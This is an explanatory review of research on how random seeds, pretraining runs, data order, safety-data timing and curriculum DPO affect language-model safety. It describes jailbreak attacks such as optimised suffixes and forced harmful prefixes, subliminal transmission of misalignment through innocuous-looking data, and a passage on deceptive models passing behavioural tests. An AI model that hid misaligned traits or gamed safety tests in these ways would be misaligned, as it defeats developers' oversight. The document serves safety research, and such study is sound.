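Safety data can matter more than the random seed or the starting weights. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, and the judged attack success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The weak spots of models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of only 0.558 when their safety data differed, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The lower correlation came almost entirely from prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset whose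 training examples were among those removed. On the other jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.821. So the pretraining run is the main influence on a model's weak spots only when the safety training stays the same.

### A yardstick for the other levers

These measurements give a rough test for any experiment that compares two training setups. Within one data recipe, the average attack success rate has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. The combined standard error for a single model is about √(2.7² + 2.1²), or 3.4 points. Both models in a comparison have this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, about 9.5 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

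| Models in each condition | Standard error per condition | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| One, each from its own pretraining run | 3.44 points | 9.5 points |
| Two, from two pretraining runs | 2.43 points | 6.7 points |
| Three, from three pretraining runs | 1.99 points | 5.5 points |
| Twelve, from twelve pretraining runs (extrapolated) | about 1 point | 2.8 points |
| One, with both conditions built on the same base model | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

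The last row applies to most fine-tuning experiments. If both conditions start from the same base model, its chance quirks affect both and largely cancel out. But the comparison is then weak evidence about other base models, on which the lever might work better, worse or not at all.

A lever can have a real effect and still miss the threshold. If the true effect were exactly 9.5 points, the measured difference would fall below the threshold half the time. Without repeated runs, even the direction of a small difference is uncertain. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model per recipe, the order contradicted the six-model averages in 23% of cases.

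These numbers are only a rough guide to other studies. They come from one family of billion-parameter models and a single form of post-training. They also depend on the judge, WildGuard, which misclassifies many refusals as compliance. It put the average attack success rate at 53%, while a correction based on human labels gives 28%. If that correction applies evenly, 9.5 points as measured by WildGuard correspond to about 5 points after correction.

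The amount of noise differs between measures. On harmless prompts the standard error of one model is 4.5 points, which raises the threshold to 12.5 points. A model that almost never complies has less room to vary, so a smaller difference could be meaningful there. Emergent misalignment also varies between seeds, but this experiment did not measure by how much. Pretraining may not always matter more, either. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that in BERT models a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on individual predictions than a new fine-tuning seed did.

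A sensible rule for attack success rates is to distrust a difference of less than about 5 points between single models and to take a difference of more than 10 points seriously. A difference of 5 to 10 points should be checked with repeated runs.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

The noise from fine-tuning alone can be larger than the 2.1 points in the table. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on existing versions of two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that leave out safety-related questions. They repeated each setup with five seeds and tested every model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the harmful response rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

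Some of those nine points are measurement error. The models' answers were partly random, and Fraser and colleagues found that a single model's score also changed when they repeated the test. With 440 requests answered once each, that randomness alone could add a standard error of up to 2 points. The nine-point range is also the widest among several setups, so it is larger than the typical spread.

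The main result, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. Randomness in the choice of words had a smaller effect. It raised Llama's average harmfulness, but a researcher who fine-tuned only one model could have concluded the opposite. The training data mattered far more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama had generated itself, most of the increase in harmfulness disappeared.

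Safety training also appears to change a given base model in much the same way each time. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons whose activity changed most during safety training in three models of about seven billion parameters. Copying the activity of about 5% of the neurons from the safety-trained model into the model as it was before safety training reproduced over 90% of the safety improvement. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and the correlation of their rankings also exceeded 95%.

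This agrees well with the 0.984 correlation between models from one pretraining run, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons already exist in the base model. But their fine-tuning method only turns the activity of existing neurons up or down without changing the original weights, so the result may look more stable than it would with full fine-tuning. They also compared seeds only on the same base model, so the overlap does not show that two pretraining runs would develop matching neurons.

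### Choosing the starting point

A new seed gives another random start from the same distribution. A developer can also change that distribution or choose particular starting weights, and either could have a much larger effect. For example, in the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0,0) and from (0,3) led to different answers because the single training example never moved the weights parallel to the line of zero loss.

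Weight decay removes that difference. With a decay of 5% per step, the distance between the two runs along the line halves about every 14 steps, and both end up near (1.82, 0.91). How much of the difference remains depends on the total decay, λΣη, which is the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates. Training for longer without decay would leave the difference in place.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They varied the size of the random starting weights by a factor of 25 and averaged the results of ten seeds at each size. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every size, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data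 instead of 300 made almost no difference.

Adam and two related optimizers cut the spread to between 4 and 5 points. SGD with a larger learning rate and an L2 penalty cut it to 0.3 points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe cut it to zero. Das and colleagues conclude that the techniques that make networks generalise well also remove the effect of the initial scale. Developers of large language models mostly use Adam-type optimizers with weight decay, so the size of the random starting weights is probably a poor lever for them.

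This does not conflict with the large differences between pretraining runs, because Das and colleagues compared averages over seeds, which leave out the variation from one run to the next. Results can vary between runs even if their average does not depend on where training started.

Starting weights that come from earlier training can nearly erase the differences between architectures. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks and adjusts its starting weights so that it learns the next task quickly. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues meta-trained 430 models of four architectures. One task was to infer a rule, such as "red and striped", from a few labelled objects. With ten examples, the architectures reached between 78% and 86% accuracy after 200 training steps from random starting weights. From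 meta-learned weights, they all reached about 94% after a single step.

Good starting weights can therefore provide an inductive bias that people usually attribute to the architecture. The method also learned a separate learning rate for each weight, so the benefit did not come from the starting weights alone. Even with this start, every architecture failed badly on problems that were very different from the meta-training tasks. Bencomo and colleagues did not test any safety behaviour, and starting weights that make refusal easy to learn might also fail on unfamiliar attacks.

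Meta-learned starting weights count as a strict lever if we look only at the final stage of training, where the loss and the data stay the same. But their bias comes from an earlier stage with its own data and loss. The same is true of every pretrained model that a developer fine-tunes, so choosing such starting weights mostly means choosing the earlier training that produced them.

### When a shared start transmits a trait

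Subliminal learning is striking evidence that starting weights can matter for safety. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, had it generate data that seemed unrelated to the trait, and fine-tuned a student model on that data. In one experiment, they instructed the teacher to love owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

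The effect also occurred with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The teacher's trait usually passed to the student only if both came from the same base model. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. The main exception was between two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly shared an initialization. Language models also differ in size and pretraining data, but a test with small digit classifiers isolated the effect of the starting weights. The student trained on images of noise and copied only the teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It then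 classified over half of real digits correctly if it had started from the same random weights as its teacher, but the effect disappeared if the starting weights were different.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this for a single small step. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights w, and that training has moved the teacher to w + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs for some input change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one gradient step with learning rate η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

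ηε · JᵀJd

The overlap of this step with the teacher's direction d is ηε‖Jd‖², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the input. If the teacher reached its position by a step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, unless the overlap is zero. This holds even if the student is never trained on that loss or the data behind it.

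In the two-weight model, a teacher starts at (0,0), takes one step on the example "the answer for (2,1) is 5", and reaches (1, 0.5). It then outputs 1 for the unrelated input (1,0). A student that also starts at (0,0) and takes one step towards this output moves to (0.1, 0). Its prediction for (2,1) rises from 0 to 0.2, so its loss on the teacher's example, which it was not trained on, falls from 12.5 to 11.52.

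The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights. A student at (1.5, 0) predicts 1.5 for (1,0), so copying the teacher moves it down to (1.45, 0). Its prediction for (2,1) falls from 3 to 2.9, further from the correct answer. The input also matters. For (1,−2), the teacher and the first student both predict 0, so training on that input doesn't change the student's weights.

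The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of large ones. The experiments measure that strength only for the traits and models they tested. Still, they suggest that a developer who trains a student on another model's outputs should be able to block most hidden transmission by starting from an unrelated base model, without changing the loss or the data. Filtering the data for visible signs of the trait did not work. Using an unrelated base model would also block good traits, since the mathematics is the same for good and bad ones.

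### Training several runs and keeping the safest

If runs differ by luck, a developer could train several and release the one that does best on safety tests. Using the yardstick and assuming that results follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of ten post-training seeds to have an attack success rate about 3.2 points below average, and the best of three pretraining runs to be about 2.3 points below.

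In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, post-training one model took about 30 hours on an H200 graphics processor and pretraining took about 745, so trying ten post-training seeds would take less than half the computation of one extra pretraining run. The gain from either is small compared with that from changing the safety data, which lowered the attack success rate by 24 points.

A developer also can't save money by comparing the base models first. Chang and colleagues found that measurements on base models did not predict a run's particular weak spots, so every candidate has to go through safety training before the comparison. Sharing the winning seed doesn't give other developers a way to reproduce the model either, because repeating the pretraining with that seed produces a model hardly more similar to the winner than one from any other seed.

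If the test is noisy, the top score will overstate how good the winning model is. Suppose that ten models truly differ by a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the test adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top score would then be about 4.5 points above average, but the model that earned it would truly be only about 2.3 points better than average. A second test on fresh prompts would reveal the difference. If a paper reports only the best of several runs, readers can't see this difference or how much the results vary between runs.

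Each run has its own weak spots, so choosing the model with the lowest score on a known set of attacks favours one whose weak spots lie outside that set. Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind does not fix this. The chosen model could also be one that refuses too much in general, particularly since refusals of harmless prompts vary so much between runs, so the developer would have to test resistance to attacks and refusals of harmless prompts together. Although every run uses the same loss function, the test used to choose between them acts as an additional objective, with the usual risk that models satisfy it without being safer.

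Selecting among runs works even less well against deceptive models. Choosing among eight runs can improve the odds of a rare good outcome by a factor of eight at most, or three bits in Hubinger's terms. If training favoured deception by ten bits, all eight runs would probably produce deceptive models. Even if one run produced a non-deceptive model, a behavioural test could not identify it, because a deceptive model would try to pass the same test.

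Differences between runs can also help block jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues considered a system of two models that answers only if neither refuses. Pairing models from different pretraining runs reduced the share of reliably successful jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as pairing models from the same run, compared with the factor of 1.5 they had predicted. There was no detectable increase in refusals of harmless prompts. However, such a system has to run two models for every request.

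## Does it matter when safety data appears in pretraining?

Chang and colleagues detected no effect from randomly shuffling the data, but a developer can also put all the safety data first or hold it back until the model has trained on most of its other text.

### Why two orders give two models

Suppose a model takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, where g_A is A's gradient and η is the learning rate. By then B's gradient has changed too, and its curvature H_B determines how much. The curvature, also called the Hessian, is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. To a good approximation, the second step uses the gradient

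g_B − ηH_B g_A

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls the second part the entanglement term, because it exists only if the model trained on A first. Adding up the steps in each order gives:

- A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A
- B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Here θ is the starting point. The two orders therefore differ by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

We can check this on a model with a single weight w. A has loss ½w², which pulls the weight towards 0, and B has loss ½(w − 1)², which pulls it towards 1. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. If A comes first, the weight stays at 0 and B then moves it to 0.5. If B comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and A then pulls it back to 0.25. At the start the gradients are 0 for A and −1 for B, and both curvatures are 1, so the formula gives 0.25 × (1·0 − 1·(−1)) = 0.25. This is exactly the gap between the two results, because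 the curvature is constant.

Each target has more influence when it comes last, and longer phases strengthen this effect. With ten steps on each target, the weight ends at about 0.999 if B comes last and about 0.001 if A does. Order matters when two kinds of data compete for the same weights, but a large network has more room to satisfy both. If training on each target leaves the other's gradient unchanged, both terms in the formula are zero and the order makes no difference.

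Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in the formula shrinks at least as fast as η³ if the losses are smooth enough. Sweeney also used the formula to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to get a lower loss on a third. In instruction fine-tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step on each dataset and 73.1% with 20 steps. In a larger test on a Llama model with 50 steps, it was right 65.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) confirms the formula to within about 1% for small steps, but warns that it is exact only for one small step. The formula explains why order can matter, but developers can't use it to decide where to put safety data in a long pretraining run.

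The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), an optimizer that stores information about earlier gradients makes the effect of order proportional to η, which is much larger than η² when steps are small. Momentum can even give earlier data more influence than later data. If the single-weight model carries 90% of each step over into the next, A then B still ends at 0.5, but B then A ends at 0.7. B's pull counts almost twice when it comes first, while training stops before A's step can carry over. So even the rule that later data has more influence needs testing on real models.

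### Starting safety data at different times

The main experiment on timing uses data that Maini, Goyal and colleagues created for *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful texts so that they explained the dangers. They turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then made those dialogues into articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text.

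The tag allows a safer way of generating answers. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Maini and colleagues' version, SafeBeam, first discards the half of the candidates after which the model is most likely to generate the warning tag.

Maini and colleagues tested their models after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, here school maths problems. The attack success rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on the raw text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the harmless part. It fell to 33.6% with the rewritten text, 25.1% with the refusals added, and 20.0% with the ethics articles as well. With tags and SafeBeam it was about 8%. When they introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, it was about 30%. That suggests introducing tags early helps, but tagging during pretraining also exposes the model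 to far more tags.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) then varied when the safety data began. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then, a model saw only harmless text. After pretraining, all models went through the same instruction tuning, which included some refusal training, and the same benign fine-tuning. The researchers tested them with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely.

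| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model that never received safety data was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for harmless text alone. The optimised jailbreaks in the last row are strings of characters that a search program appends to a request until the model begins its answer with "Sure". Models given safety data after a delay resisted these jailbreaks better, which complicates the advice to start early when using SafeBeam.

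Starting early didn't make the models noticeably less helpful. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but more of the answers they gave were helpful.

Average accuracy on seven capability tests was 37.2% when safety data was included from the start of pretraining, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with no safety data. Most of the decline between the 0% and 60% starts came from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 12.7% to 5.8%. Sam and colleagues attribute the advantage of an early start to the high quality of the synthetic text. Another likely reason is that the rewritten texts preserve facts that are missing when a model trains only on harmless text.

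Sam and colleagues suggest that a delayed start helps because the model learns language and general knowledge first. Safety training might then connect to concepts the model has already formed, which would make it harder for later fine-tuning to undo. Safety data that came too early might compete with basic learning and produce only shallow rules of thumb. SafeBeam, by contrast, relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful content, and an early start gives the model more training on that association.

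They offer these explanations as hypotheses and have some evidence for the one about SafeBeam. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless text using a model's internal activations. The classifiers did best on models that had seen tagged data from the start.

### Timing, amount and luck

A later start also means less safety data. Starting at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens in which it can appear, and starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. A model that starts at 0% gets about two and a half times as much as one that starts at 60%, so the experiment changes the content of pretraining as well as its order. The SafeBeam results can be explained without timing, because a model that sees more tags should learn them better.

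Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. If timing didn't matter and more data were always better, the 0% start would have produced the safest model with ordinary sampling too. This is a fair argument against the simplest explanation, but the best amount could lie somewhere in the middle, and a moderate amount would then work best whenever it was added. Separating the effects of amount and timing would take an experiment that adds the same amount of safety data at different points in the run.

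The apparent advantage of a delayed start could also be luck. Sam and colleagues describe only one pretraining run for each starting time, and each run took six to seven days on 32 H100 GPUs. The "5 seeds" behind the error bands on their attack results are five sets of answers sampled from the same model, and the seeds for the classifiers come from retraining the classifier five times. Neither kind of seed measures how much the results would differ with a second pretraining run.

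Judging by Chang and colleagues' experiment, two models from separate pretraining runs should differ by about 9.5 points before we rule out chance. Maini and colleagues' closest equivalents to never including safety data and including it from the start scored 43.8% and 20.0% after benign fine-tuning, a gap of 23.8 points. A delayed start would have to bring the rate down to about 10% to be convincingly better than including safety data from the start.

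Even if the three starting times were equally good, one of the two delayed starts would perform best two times in three by chance. Agreement between the base, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models doesn't add much evidence, because chance effects from the same pretraining run carry over to all three. The experiment gives good reason to include safety data at some point, but only weak evidence that starting at 20% is better than starting at 0%.

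### The same text in a different order

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) isolated the effect of data order. They started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining on two blocks of 500 million tokens each. One block was filtered web text, and the other was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They trained one copy of the model on the safety text last and another copy on it first.

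Both copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) on general preference data. As a side effect, DPO made them refuse fewer of these requests. The table gives the drop in each copy's refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
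| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 | 15.9 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 | 15.0 |

When the safety text came first, the copy lost about as much refusal as models trained only on web text. Both copies were trained on exactly the same data, so data order is a strict lever here, and the amount of safety data cannot explain the result.

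Lu and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but the seeds covered only the fine-tuning, DPO and testing. They ran the continued pretraining once for each order. To be cautious, we can treat the two copies as if they came from entirely separate pretraining runs. With three post-training seeds each, the difference would then need to be at least

1.96 × √2 × √(2.7² + 2.1²/3) ≈ 8.2 points

The average difference of 15 points is well above this rough threshold, which makes it the best evidence here that order alone can affect safety.

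Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, also changed only the data order, this time across all of pretraining. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, in random order or sorted by one of three linguistic scores: how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. At one billion parameters, they tested only the random and verb-based orders.

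To look for phases in the training of the 14-million-parameter models, they tracked 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and fitted a statistical model that assigns each moment of training to one of five states. The models went through the same phases whatever the data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, sorting by word frequency kept a model in the second phase longer.

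Order still affected what the models learned. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-based order in one small model removed most of its accuracy advantage. The effects on training stability were clearest in the smallest models and had mostly faded by 410 million parameters.

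Elgaar and Amiri did not test safety. Their result suggests that reordering data doesn't completely change the course of a model's training, but a change in refusal could easily fail to show up in a few broad statistics. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, DPO changed the weights of a web-text model and a safety-text model by almost the same amount, about 0.17% of their size, yet refusal fell by different amounts in the two models.

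Even with a fixed set of examples, it can be hard to tell which aspect of the order matters. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code early and more general web text late, so Elgaar and Amiri can't say whether the effects came from the text's difficulty or its source. Lu and colleagues' experiment shows that the safety text worked better at the end, but it compares only two positions, both late in the model's training up to that point.

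### What a late dose can do

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the content of the last block instead of its position. They took six copies of a model trained on 49 billion tokens and trained each on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy but only 24.0 for the safety-text copy.

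A developer who tested the two models before DPO would have seen no reason to prefer the second. This path dependence is awkward because a model's training history affects how it responds to later training but doesn't show in its current behaviour.

The 8.2-point difference is right at the cautious threshold, but other tests support it. The safety-text copy also lost less when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, dropping 6.1 points while the web-text copy dropped 16.9. In a different model, Pythia, the losses under DPO were 10.5 points with safety text and 25.3 with web text. The type of text mattered too. Mathematical text gave no protection, and neither did essays on how AI should behave, although these contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests.

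The safety-text copy of OLMo 2 also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability tests. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. So the late safety text mainly preserved the model's tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones.

The effect may also be hard to reproduce in a fully trained model. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. If the effect depends on the share of training tokens, a 1% share for the last model would be 40 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of distinct safety text, so they would have had to repeat it more than 180 times.

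In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested late data on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training. They wrote synthetic documents about AI systems that face a tempting but harmful option and choose the right one. They measured how often a model, told that it is an AI assistant, picks the harmful option in two-choice questions. Including these documents throughout training lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about situations the documents had not specifically covered.

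Two further models were trained on the documents only late, one during the last 9% of training and the other during the last 1%. In the base models, inserting the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on such documents throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one trained on them in the last 1%.

Tice and colleagues, like Sam and colleagues, changed both the amount of data and its timing. The model that read the documents throughout saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the late models saw only 500 million. Comparing the two late models doesn't isolate order either. They read the same documents, but these made up about 1% of the text for one model and half for the other, which also trained for an extra billion tokens. Each condition had one pretraining run, and the error bars reflect only variation across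 eight prompt wordings, so the two-point gap after post-training is weak evidence of a real difference. The useful result is that adding the documents late worked almost as well with about a tenth of the data.

Adding safety data late also takes less compute to test, because a developer can try several versions on copies of one pretrained model. According to Tice and colleagues, a full run takes about 20,000 H100 hours.

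Late data can do harm in the same way. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AI only late in training, the model made more harmful choices, and the increase persisted after post-training. When they added such documents throughout training, the model chose the harmful option less often after post-training than a model trained without them. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. In their tests, the documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

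## Does ordering examples from easy to hard make safety training hold better?

Safety text seems to protect refusal better when it comes late in pretraining, and developers can also order the examples within safety training. Curriculum learning, which orders examples from easy to hard, has a mixed record. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers, many of them on a pool of examples that grew during training, with examples added easiest first, hardest first, or in random order. On standard benchmarks, all three orders did about equally well, and none clearly beat ordinary training. Starting with easy examples helped when training was short or many labels were wrong.

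### Direct Preference Optimisation and its reference model

Most research on curricula for safety uses Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how far the model has moved towards the safe answer and away from the unsafe one since the copy was made. The constant β sets how strongly the loss discourages drift from the reference.

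At the start the two models are identical, so m = 0. Each step then pushes m up with a force proportional to σ(−βm). With β = 0.1, σ(−βm) falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to about 0.12 at m = 20, so pairs the model has already learned have less and less influence.

If the developer replaces the reference with the current model, m returns to zero for every pair and the push returns to full strength. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal solution that DPO aims for:

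π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where r is the reward that the preferences imply. Suppose a developer trains to this solution three times on the same preferences, updating the reference each time. The exponents add up to 3r/β, which is what a single round with β/3 would give. In this ideal case, updating the reference is just a roundabout way of lowering β.

The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open how well DPO models generalise to inputs unlike their training data. This matters for safety because attackers also use such inputs.

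### A curriculum for safe answers

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran the main test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the safety guardrails, so the models had to learn safe behaviour from the new training.

They first had to clean the data. In one of their two source datasets, 82% of the "chosen" answers were unsafe, because the label only meant the answer was the safer of two. In the other, 87% of the "rejected" answers were safe. Filtering left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, and every method in the comparison used them.

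To score difficulty, Kumar and colleagues had each model answer every prompt before training. A separate program turned the model's answer and the pair's safe and unsafe answers into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the model's answer's similarity to the safe answer minus its similarity to the unsafe one. A high score marks an easy pair, because the model already answers much as it should.

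The full method then combines three changes:

- It splits the pairs into three stages, from easy to hard.
- Within each stage, it draws examples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones.
- After each of the first two stages, it replaces the reference model with the current model.

Kumar and colleagues trained each version with three seeds and tested it on three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training prompts. The harmful response rate averaged 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the full method. Across five jailbreak attacks, the full method reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed close to zero, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

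The rate fell most for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, from 29.7% to 7.5%. For common kinds, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both are reductions of about three quarters, so the method seems to make the models safer overall rather than specifically better at generalising.

### How much of the gain comes from order?

Kumar and colleagues also trained models with only some of the changes. The table averages their results over the three models. The last column covers the two attacks for which they report results for all five methods. One forces the model to begin its reply with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and the other adds an optimised string to the request.

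| Method | Order of pairs | Growing pool | Reference updated | Harmful response rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | No | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Fixed order | Easy to hard | No | No | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | No | Yes | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Growing pool | Gradually harder | Yes | No | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Full method | Three stages, gradually harder within each | Yes | Yes | 9.9% | 15.7% |

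Only the fixed order is strictly a lever outside the loss function. It accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points by which the full method lowers the harmful response rate. The reduction was 5.7 points on Llama, 3.7 on Qwen and 3.2 on Yi. Based on repeated runs, a difference between two sets of three fine-tuning seeds on one base model should exceed about 3.4 points before it is treated as more than seed noise. Qwen's results varied far more between seeds than that threshold assumes, so its reduction could easily be luck. The overall effect is small but probably real, since the rate fell for every model on every test set.

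Kumar and colleagues did not try a hard-to-easy order. In the hardest pairs, the untrained model's answer most resembles the unsafe answer. An easy-to-hard order puts these pairs last, where they may have more influence. The benefit could therefore come from training on the hardest pairs last, even if the easy pairs do nothing to prepare the model for them.

The growing pool lowers the rate by 9.7 points, but it changes how often the model sees each pair as well as the order. At a fraction s of the way through training, the pool holds roughly the easiest √s of the pairs. A quarter of the way through, for example, it holds the easiest half. Let d be a pair's rank in difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when s = d², and from then on training draws it 1/√s times as often as it would from the full dataset. Adding this up from s = d² to s = 1 gives

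relative number of appearances = 2(1 − d)

So the easiest tenth of the pairs appear 19 times as often as the hardest tenth. Over five passes' worth of training, a pair in the easiest tenth appears nine or ten times on average, and one in the hardest tenth appears 0.5 times. If the program draws each batch at random from the pool, more than half of the pairs in the hardest tenth never appear. This makes the growing pool a borderline lever. Kumar and colleagues didn't run a fair control, which would draw the pairs with the same frequencies but in random order.

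How often a model sees easy and hard examples probably matters more than their order. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four models with DPO on two general preference datasets. Keeping only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs improved the models' answers, and sorting those pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so mislabelled pairs were probably not the main problem. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

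Gao and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not safety. Other researchers favour hard examples. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs that an already aligned model can barely tell apart. In safety fine-tuning, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half mostly shifted the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Whether to favour hard examples is a decision about which data to use, not what order to use it in.

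### What updating the reference adds

The third ingredient comes from Curri-DPO, a method for making models more helpful that Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. For every prompt, they paired the best of four answers with each of the other three. They treated pairs with a larger gap in quality as easier, trained on the easiest pairs first, and updated the reference model after each stage.

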